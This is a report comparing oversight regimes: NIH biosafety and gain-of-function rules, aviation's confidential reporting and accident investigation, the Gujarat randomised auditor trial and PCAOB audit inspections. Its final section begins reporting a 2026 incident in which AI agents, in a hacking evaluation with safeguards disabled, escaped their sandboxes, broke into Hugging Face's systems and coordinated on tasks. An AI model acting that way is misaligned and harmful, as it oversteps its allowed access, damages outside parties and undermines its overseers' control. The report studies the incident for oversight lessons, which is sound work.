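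An institution could redact trade secrets and details that would directly compromise its security or the nation's. It could not redact widely available facts, and NIH's examples of such facts include the names of select agents used in research. A university might therefore have to publish on its own website a report that CDC could not lawfully release. It is less clear how often this would happen, because the draft lets research that another federal agency regulates proceed under that agency's oversight once it has the necessary approvals.

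The NIH draft covers only research that may put human health at risk, which leaves a gap for animal diseases. An American laboratory that let unmodified foot-and-mouth virus escape would have to notify the Select Agent Program, but the draft would not require it to tell the public.

None of this is in force. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to mid-November, described the draft as still under consideration. If NIH adopts the policy, it will take effect six months after publication.

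### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

In a separate policy on 20 July, the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways, such as by helping it spread more easily, infect new hosts, or resist vaccines and treatments. The prohibition applies if the work aims at such a result or runs a substantial risk of it, and if the result could do serious harm to society.

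"Potential" gain-of-function research, which could produce such a result, may still receive funding after a review. A university virologist who wants to study how a bat virus adapts to human cells, for example, must state in writing whether the project meets either definition. If she thinks it may, she and a review committee at her university prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five qualified members without conflicts of interest. The policy encourages universities to include local residents but does not require it. A designated university official then certifies that the application is accurate.

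If a federal agency is interested in funding the project, the virologist and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to prevent prohibited research. Both documents go to an independent third-party review body, which serves the whole government and should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. The body is less independent than its name suggests, since federal agencies set it up and government officials will sit on it alongside outside experts. Its members must still confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.

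The system is most vulnerable when a scientist reports that her work does not meet the definitions. Agencies must review every such report, and the review body may audit up to 25% of them each year, but it has no required minimum. The definitions also leave room for honest disagreement. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that they cannot be reduced to a list of pathogens, so institutions will need procedures for distinguishing a "substantial" risk from a mere possibility.

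If funded research turns out to be prohibited, the scientist must stop at once and notify her university and the agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report it, both she and the university can lose their current funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. These penalties give scientists a reason to report early, but they can also fall on someone who missed a warning sign in good faith.

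Recipients also face liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly make false claims for government money. The government can recover three times its loss, plus penalties, and a private whistleblower can sue on its behalf and keep a share. The claimant must show that the false statement was material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. The policy requires recipients to confirm in advance that compliance is material. That should help the government, though the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v Escobar* (2016) that such a label does not prove materiality by itself.

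A laboratory technician is well placed to know if a certificate is false, and the Act gives her a financial reason to report it. The Act does not help a neighbour who catches the virus, because its damages compensate the government for money it should not have paid. The neighbour would still have to bring an ordinary claim and prove where the infection came from.

Whether the oversight system works depends on guidance that the agencies still have to write. The policy gives them 180 days in one passage and 120 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November 2026. Harvard Medical School's list, whose latest entry was dated 16 November, included no NIH guidance on the policy. Until its requirements are ready, NIH is keeping on hold the research it had already flagged as potentially dangerous.

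### Privately funded laboratories

A hypothetical company, Brackwater Bio, uses private investment to make a seasonal flu virus spread more easily between ferrets. Seasonal flu is not on the select agent list, so Brackwater does not have to register with the program or undergo its inspections. It takes no federal money, so it does not need an Institutional Biosafety Committee or have to report incidents to NIH. The July policy "strongly encouraged" such institutions to adopt equivalent oversight, but the only consequence it mentions is that refusing may affect their chances of federal funding later, which does not matter to a company that never wants any. Workplace-safety law would still protect Brackwater's staff, but it is not designed to decide whether the experiment should be done.

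Federal oversight covers some privately funded research. The Select Agent Program covers private laboratories that hold listed agents, and commercial companies made up 17% of its registered organisations in 2024. Under the July policy, an institution with federal life-science funding must assess all its life-science research, including projects funded by private donors. Once a year, it must also report to its main federal funder any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work that has other funding. The funder will treat these reports as business information where appropriate, so the public may not see them.

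The July policy states in a footnote that stopping such research everywhere would require legislation. NIH asked commenters how it might encourage voluntary compliance at institutions outside its authority. Persuasion may work on companies that want a good reputation with insurers and investors, but it is least likely to work on careless ones.

Canada closed much of this gap by basing oversight on the pathogen and covering a far wider range of pathogens. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, a laboratory generally needs a licence to work with germs of moderate risk or above, even common ones such as *Salmonella*, however it is funded. Since December 2015, licensed laboratories have had to report exposures to the Public Health Agency of Canada, which publishes national figures each year. In most years from 2016 to 2022, laboratories reported a few dozen exposure incidents.

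The American count of 273 releases does not show that Canadian laboratories are safer, because it covers only select agents but includes many hospital accidents, whereas Canadian law exempts some routine diagnostic work from licensing. The advantage of the Canadian system is that one authority collects reports from public and private laboratories on the same terms, so it can see trends that neither American regime could. Like the American figures, the published Canadian figures are totals, so residents cannot learn from them which laboratory had an accident.

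### Publicity, security and candour

The NIH draft, by contrast, would identify the institution in every report. Its supporters can argue that local people have no other way to judge a nearby laboratory. A university might also replace a failed door seal sooner if it knew its neighbours would read about the failure.

Security is a weaker objection to the draft than to opening the Select Agent Program's files. Room numbers and details of locks would help a thief most, and the form excludes room numbers and lets institutions redact the details of locks.

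A more serious risk is that publication could make people less candid. A researcher who pricks her finger may hesitate to report it if the account will appear online under her supervisor's name. Even if she is not named, her job title may identify her in a group of four. A published root-cause analysis could also help a claimant's lawyer, and the NIH form offers no safe harbour. Institutions might therefore write reports too cautious to learn from, or decide that a doubtful case was not an incident.

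It is unknown how much publishing the reports would discourage people from reporting accidents. The current system already does so to some extent, since anyone can request the reports. Publication could also expose under-reporting. If a large university posted no accidents for three years while similar ones posted dozens, a journalist or an NIH official would have reason to ask why. But a university with a long list may have the most honest staff, so ranking institutions by their totals would punish the honest reporting that NIH wants.

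Even if laboratories posted their incident reports online, the reports would be scattered over hundreds of university websites and redacted by different criteria, making them hard to search for a common cause. CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, a summary for research institutions, describes a proposed centre that would analyse data on biosafety incidents. Some biosafety specialists have called for a national database that would also include near misses, usually citing aviation's confidential reporting system as the model. If several laboratories had recorded inconsistent results from their tests for live spores, someone might have questioned Dugway's method before a customer did.

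NIH can cut off an institution's money and CDC can suspend its registration, so neither is ideally placed to run a database that depends on candid reports. The existing confidential channels, which can also lead to enforcement, receive few reports. The health and agriculture departments' inspectors general accept reports from the public about select agents, but they pass them to the Select Agent Program to check whether a laboratory has broken the rules. They received one report in 2024 and no more than five in any year since 2015. Whoever runs a near-miss database would need to promise that a technician who reports a mistake without serious consequences will not lose her job over it, and that her laboratory will not lose its grant. The promise could not cover an accident that infected someone, because the database would then become a way to hide the incidents that the public most needs to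 know about.

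## Confidential reporting and accident investigation in aviation

The aviation reporting system that biosafety specialists hope to copy grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The Boeing 727 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in a storm when its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a ridge in Virginia. All 92 people on board died.

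Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the high ground. They reported it to United's new internal safety programme, and United warned its own pilots. *ASRS*, a NASA paper from about 2002, explains that there was then no channel for warning other airlines. *Secret is safe*, a 2018 article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, adds that United had also told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the wording of clearances confused its crews. The FAA replied that it did not know what to do with the information.

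### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA opened its own reporting programme in spring 1975 and received no reports in the first six months. Pilots who reported their own mistakes would have been reporting them to the agency that could suspend the certificates they needed to fly. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports. It proposed NASA, which studied human error in flying and had no power to punish anyone.

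NASA agreed, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for most of it and NASA runs it. Billings, a NASA doctor who helped found the system, counted 1,464 reports in its first quarter. Having NASA receive the reports may not explain the whole increase, because the FAA's deputy administrator had also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported.

### How a report loses its author

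Anyone may send NASA a report, online or by post. An identification strip at the top of the form has the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If the report describes a serious hazard, they remove the names and send an alert to an organisation that can deal with it, such as the FAA or an airport. They combine reports of the same event and may telephone a reporter to clarify a detail.

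NASA then returns the date-stamped strip to the reporter and keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved and may, for example, replace an airport's name with "ZZZ". They then destroy the original report. They add the most useful reports, about 7% of the total in 2018, to a public database. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let its analysts hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

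A pilot can use the returned strip to prove to the FAA that she reported an event, without showing the FAA what she wrote. She needs that proof because the FAA may learn of the same event from radar or another pilot.

The system gives reporters two protections. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The other protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation elsewhere. The FAA may still record the violation, but under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend a certificate if all four of these conditions hold:

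- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
- In the five years before the event, no FAA enforcement action had found that the person broke aviation law or regulations.
- The person proves that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known of it.

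Suppose a private pilot misreads a chart and strays into restricted airspace. If she reports it on the sixth day, the FAA may put the violation on her record, but she can keep flying. If she does it again three years later, she can send another report, but the FAA can suspend her because of the earlier finding. If she had entered the airspace deliberately to take photographs, she would not have been eligible for the waiver at all.

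NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached. Confidentiality therefore covers only near misses and smaller incidents.

### What the reports achieve

NASA usually receives more than 10,000 safety reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 260 from mechanics, and issued 36 alerts.

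One alert concerned a solar power plant in the California desert. Pilots had reported that its mirrors were sending blinding light into their cockpits. The warnings also reached the California Energy Commission. The plant eventually repositioned the mirrors, which had been reflecting surplus sunlight into the sky, and complaints fell. The FAA had approved the plant, but its approval had not prevented the hazard that the pilots identified.

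NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. It sent 130 alerts in the system's first quarter and received 108 responses, 70 of which described action under way.

### Why the reports cannot measure frequency

The number of reports depends on how many events occur and what share of them people choose to report. Suppose 1,000 crews misread a clearance one year and 200 report it. The next year, 500 crews make the mistake and 300 report it. Reports have risen by half because a larger share of crews reported the mistake, even though fewer made it. An analyst who sees only the reports can't tell whether the mistake has become more or less common.

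The ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The increase does not show that flying became more dangerous, because online forms made reporting easier and airlines began to forward reports from their own programmes. People who broke a rule also have more reason to report than people who merely saw something odd, because they may have their penalty waived.

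NASA does not investigate most reports, so their details may be wrong. According to the FAA, flight recorders show that even senior pilots misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. The agency advises against using the reports to establish trends but considers them useful for finding hazards.

NASA also telephoned a sample of pilots to try to measure how often events occur. The National Academies found that many answers were implausibly large and that the sample included too many pilots of wide-body aircraft. Even a survey designed to count events may therefore count them inaccurately.

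### The Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. Until 1975 it relied on the Department of Transportation for administration, even though it had to investigate the FAA, part of the same department. Congress then made it fully independent. Defra, by contrast, licensed Pirbright while depending on its laboratory.

NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, question anyone with relevant knowledge, copy records and demand evidence by subpoena, which federal courts enforce (NTSB, 2021). They have first access to the wreckage and decide who tests it and how. The aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage and its own internal documents about the accident until the NTSB releases them. Under such a rule, Larkfield, the invented company whose dosing agent killed a patient, would not have been allowed to delete its logs after 90 days.

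The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot require them. It has long urged the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Congress was still debating such a requirement in March 2026. The NTSB attributed the collision partly to problems in the FAA's air traffic organisation, according to FlightGlobal's *Firing of NTSB member Todd Inman comes amid battle in Washington*.

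The NTSB has five members, no more than three of them from one party. Its independence has become less secure since the White House dismissed its vice chair in May 2025 and member Todd Inman in March 2026. The White House accused Inman of misconduct, which he denied (Los Angeles Times, *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct*, 2026). In June the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*, 2026). If the ruling extends to the NTSB, members who criticise the government's air traffic control will have little protection from dismissal. Another departure would leave only three members unless someone took a vacant seat before 2 October (Ryan, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, 2026).

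### Manufacturers inside the investigation

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year. It lacks the staff to know every engine and control system in detail, so it invites companies and unions to join its investigations as "parties". According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, only the FAA has a right to take part. The NTSB chooses the other parties for their technical knowledge.

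In an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the aircraft maker's engineers may help examine the wreckage and check the factual report for errors. They must follow the NTSB's instructions, and the company can lose its place in the investigation if it withholds information. It must also share the findings of any internal review of the accident. Parties to the investigation do not take part in the final analysis, but they may submit proposed findings, which the NTSB publishes.

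Lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents claimants cannot serve as party representatives. Lawyers for victims' families complained that the NTSB relied on likely defendants for information while shutting the families out (Salon, 1999). Defenders of the arrangement replied that every party has a conflict of interest, so their rivalry produces balanced findings. That is plausible when an airline, a pilots' union and a manufacturer blame one another, but much less so if they would all prefer to blame a dead pilot or the weather.

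The NTSB's chairman commissioned a study of the problem from RAND, a research organisation. The resulting report, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), recommended strengthening the party process. If it were abolished, investigators would have to learn about an unfamiliar aircraft from documents. Letting families nominate an independent engineer would be a smaller change, but the NTSB's rules would have to distinguish such an expert from a claimant's representative.

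### Learning, blame and evidence in court

The NTSB does not decide who is to blame for an accident or who must pay. Fear of punishment discourages candour, so NASA and the NTSB are responsible for learning from aviation incidents and accidents, while the FAA and prosecutors handle punishment and the courts handle compensation.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, no part of an NTSB accident report may be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. The law also restricts access to cockpit voice recordings. Before giving a party access to one, a judge must listen to it in private and decide that the party needs it for a fair trial. The judge must then keep the recording under seal.

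Congress wanted to keep the NTSB out of litigation. If juries could read its conclusions, its view of the cause might decide a case before either side had presented its own experts. Companies would then have more reason to treat the investigation as the start of the trial.

The objection is that victims' families lose the best available account of why their relatives died. They must pay experts to repeat analysis that the government has already done, while a manufacturer whose engineers helped to examine the wreckage knows the evidence better from the start. Party representatives must certify on an NTSB form that they are not there to prepare for litigation, but the form also states that the facts they learn may later be used in court.

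The loss is smaller than it first appears, because NTSB's *Testimony of Board Employees* (2011) distinguishes the final report from the investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit. A widow can therefore use the measurements of a broken part, but she needs her own expert to testify that the break caused the crash. This rule is close to the narrower one that would have suited Larkfield, because it shields the conclusions but preserves the underlying records. It works less well for claimants who cannot afford an expert.

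### Boeing's employees as the FAA's inspectors

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check the design on its behalf, though the manufacturer still pays them. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX, which set out how Boeing would show that the aircraft met the rules. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

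The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and increased the movement it could command from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees at a time. A faulty reading from a single sensor could activate it. The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the redesign, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not.

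In 2016, Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had also withheld a 2012 simulator test result from the FAA. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure.

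Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a false sensor reading made MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, push the nose down repeatedly. Indonesian investigators found that another crew had faced the same fault in the Lion Air aircraft the night before. Helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. Their written report left out the stall warning and the switch they had used, so the mechanics and the next crew did not learn how serious the fault was. In 1974, too, a crew died without hearing enough about another crew's near miss.

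The FAA knew much more after the first crash, but it still let the aircraft fly. In December 2018 its own analysis estimated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. Some American pilots complained to the ASRS about the MAX, and one called its manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Better reporting alone would not have been enough, because the FAA relied on a warning to pilots to control the danger while Boeing prepared new software.

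A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it independently. The NTSB, which assisted the foreign investigations, found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly but had not tested how they would cope with several alarms at once. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months and required changes before it flew again. The revised MCAS compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once for each event.

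Congress changed the rules for delegation in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf at large aircraft manufacturers, and must give these employees advisers within the agency. Managers who put undue pressure on these employees face civil penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and the FAA must review the assumptions behind new safety-critical designs before it delegates the related work.

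These changes improve the FAA's access to information but leave the employees on Boeing's payroll. An expert panel required by Congress reported in 2024 that some of them still feared retaliation. The party system is less vulnerable to this conflict of interest because the manufacturer's engineers supply facts and the NTSB draws the conclusions, whereas Boeing's employees could approve parts of the design themselves. Embedded evaluators at AI companies would also work inside the business, but for an outside organisation.

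The families did not have to rely on an NTSB report to get compensation. Boeing's 2021 agreement with prosecutors included $500 million for them and about $1.77 billion for airlines. That November, Boeing accepted liability in the lawsuits brought by families of people killed in the Ethiopian crash, and those families gave up their claims for punitive damages.

### The conditions that make it work

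A single report can be useful across aviation because so many people use the same equipment. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft to the same airports with the same charts, so an instruction that confuses one crew will probably confuse another. A report is less useful to others if each operator has built its own system, or changes it so often that last year's fault no longer exists.

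Small failures must also be frequent enough to give warning before a disaster. Pilots misread clearances every month, for example, and most of them recover. These warnings are less reliable when a design is new. The MAX had been in service for less than 18 months before the Lion Air crash, and crews had little chance to learn about MCAS from one another. Regulators need to test a new design before use because nobody has yet had the near misses that would reveal its faults.

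For people to report, they must trust whoever receives their reports and see some result. NASA neither revokes licences nor sells aircraft, and the FAA states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. A committee that includes people from across the aviation industry advises on how the system runs, and NASA's monthly newsletter shows reporters what others have learned from their reports. An airline's internal programme can collect more detail about the airline's own operations, but the airline may be tempted to suppress anything that makes it look bad.

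Finally, pilots are licensed, and the FAA has other ways to discover their mistakes. A pilot who fears that radar has recorded an error can protect her licence by reporting it within ten days. A laboratory technician or software engineer usually has no licence to protect, and may be the only person who knows about a mistake. The FAA's protection would give them little reason to report, so the safe harbours proposed for AI incident reports would have to address other fears, such as dismissal or a lawsuit against their employer.

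## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

Boeing paid the employees who checked its designs for the FAA. Outside auditors usually have a similar conflict of interest, because the company they audit chooses and pays them. An auditor who reports too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They found that it made auditors more truthful and led the dirtiest factories to pollute less.

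### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because it thought government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each year, a factory with high pollution potential had to hire a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

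As safeguards, the court barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review.

Judging by their prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and some paid as little as 10,000 rupees (roughly $200). Auditors who agreed the result in advance could undercut honest competitors because they did not need to collect samples.

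### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Random assignment put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system applied to the audits for 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
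- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that checks would happen but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

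The bonus rewarded accuracy whether the factory passed or failed. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met it. They reported readings just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, for 73% of factories.

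Such bunching could occur without fraud if factories had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most of them could barely meet. In either case, independent readings would bunch in the same band. But only 19% of the repeat readings fell there, and 59% were over the limit.

An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose a figure such as 140, which passes without looking suspiciously clean. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so the invented figures hid low emissions as well as high ones. Auditors may have invented readings for clean chimneys because writing down a narrow pass was cheaper than taking a measurement.

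The table shows approximate results for all pollutants combined. Its figures are for readings rather than factories, because one factory could pass on one pollutant and fail on another.

| Share of readings within the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as compliant (the difference) | 29% | 5% |

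The new system thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the factories' emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network J-PAL, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the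 difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the factories that cleaned up had mostly been far above them. The regulator's penalties probably explain why it was mostly these factories that cleaned up, since a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution of up to one and a half times the limit, but over 70% of the time when they found more than ten times the limit.

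### What the trial cannot separate

The trial introduced all four changes together, and its sample was too small to test each one separately, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from factories no longer paying their auditors. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because reported pollution under the new system jumped when the bonus began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

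Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If a central pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, auditors known for leniency would still win work. If the fee rose but nobody checked the readings, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing results. This argument from incentives is persuasive, but the trial did not test it.

The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors they checked. About three in ten factories in each group filed no audit in a typical year, and the worst polluters may have been among them. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300.

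In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. According to J-PAL, software now chooses the auditor, and the factory again pays for its audit, at a fixed fee. The factory therefore cannot pick a lenient auditor or bargain over the price.

India's national rules of 2025 are less clear on who chooses and pays auditors. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* describes random assignment, while Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire auditors themselves. The rules ban financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit, but leave fees to later guidelines. Enforcement may be the larger problem. In Gujarat, honest reports reduced pollution mainly where factories expected severe penalties, and almost half the posts at India's state pollution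 boards were vacant in 2025.

### When nobody can repeat the measurement

The repeat checks worked because a second team could sample the same outlet with the same equipment and compare the two readings. If a rule instead required a laboratory to have "adequate" safeguards, two honest auditors might disagree about whether it did, so a difference between their reports would not show that either had lied. There would also be no numerical limit, so checkers could not look for false readings bunched below it. Auditors whose pay depended on agreeing with the checker might try to guess the checker's opinion instead of forming their own.

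Random assignment and fixed fees would be easier to copy than the repeat checks, since neither requires a known right answer to compare the auditor's findings with. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors' pay should not depend on their findings. But the trial doesn't show how well random assignment and fixed fees work without the repeat checks. Random assignment may also cost more in a complicated business, where a new auditor needs months to learn how it works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors of such businesses might need to stay for longer than a year.

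Parts of a vague standard can be made specific enough to check. For example, experts could disagree about whether Merial's acid treatment at Pirbright was adequate, but an auditor could easily have found that nobody had tested it on semi-solid waste.

### Enron and an overseer for auditors

Company accounts contain both figures that anyone can check and judgements, such as what a struggling subsidiary is worth. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen for consulting as well as auditing. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, cites those fees and Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client as an example of a conflict of interest.

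Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still hired and paid their own auditors, but the Act restricted the other services that auditors could sell them. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

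The PCAOB gets its money mainly from a fee on public companies and brokers, according to the SEC (2026). American companies therefore fund the auditors' overseer through something like Gujarat's central pool, but still pay their own auditors directly.

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years, and it must publish a report each time. Inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits, mostly those they consider risky. Under the definition in the PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms*, they record a "Part I.A deficiency" if the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it, whether or not the accounts were correct. This is one way to check auditors when the standard involves judgement, because an inspector doesn't need to know the right value to find that an auditor had no evidence for a valuation.

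### Whether audits improved

The "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The Big Four figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and the figures for all inspected firms come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025).

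| Inspection year | Big Four | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% |

Almost two decades after the Act, inspectors were finding more deficiencies each year. Audits may have become worse, or inspectors may have become stricter. The PCAOB warns that the audits it selects are not a representative sample and that results may not be comparable from year to year. Its figures also cannot show how audits changed after Enron, because the inspections did not exist before the Act.

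Rates for individual firms have changed sharply. KPMG's was 50% in 2017 and 26% in 2020, according to Compliance Week. EY's rose from 21% in 2021 to 46% in 2022, as Brasseur (2024) reported.

In 2025 the Big Four's combined rate fell to 8%. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, reported rates of 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. EY attributed its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

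George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that audits improved so much in one year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds that random variation caused the fall at 1 in 14,000. By that calculation, luck is an unlikely explanation, but better audits, more lenient inspections or an easier selection of cases could each explain the fall.

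Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that inspectors had proposed. Audit firms can challenge a draft report in private, and the four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The SEC had also replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%. Kramer acknowledges that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process confidential.

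Some evidence suggests otherwise. The PCAOB's acting chair announced improved preliminary results in 2025, before the new chair took office in February 2026. The two smaller firms in the same set of reports also did much better, with BDO's rate falling from 60% to 34% and Grant Thornton's from 48% to 33%. Favouritism towards the Big Four would not explain their improvement, although more lenient inspections of all firms might.

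Inspectors may soon examine fewer individual audits. The PCAOB's new chair, Jim Logothetis, wants them to concentrate on firms' systems of quality control, and in November 2026 the SEC approved rule changes that support his plan, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. Good internal controls could prevent more bad audits than an inspector could find by sampling. But a firm's staff can ignore good written procedures, and inspectors need to open individual files to find out whether they do. The old system in Gujarat also had sensible written rules, and the false readings were discovered only when someone else measured the pollution.

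## The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a command line, to work through a task on its own. In Gujarat, a second team could check an auditor's reading by sampling the same chimney, but a break-in can't be measured again, so anyone checking what happened needs the computer records, most of which OpenAI held.

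### The test and the attack

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off some of the safeguards it builds into its products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate it from the other agents and the open internet.

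Some of the tasks were impossible, which ExploitGym's developers had not intended. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three outside researchers who examined the incident at OpenAI's invitation, cite an estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents cannot break 30% to 40% of the target programs through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

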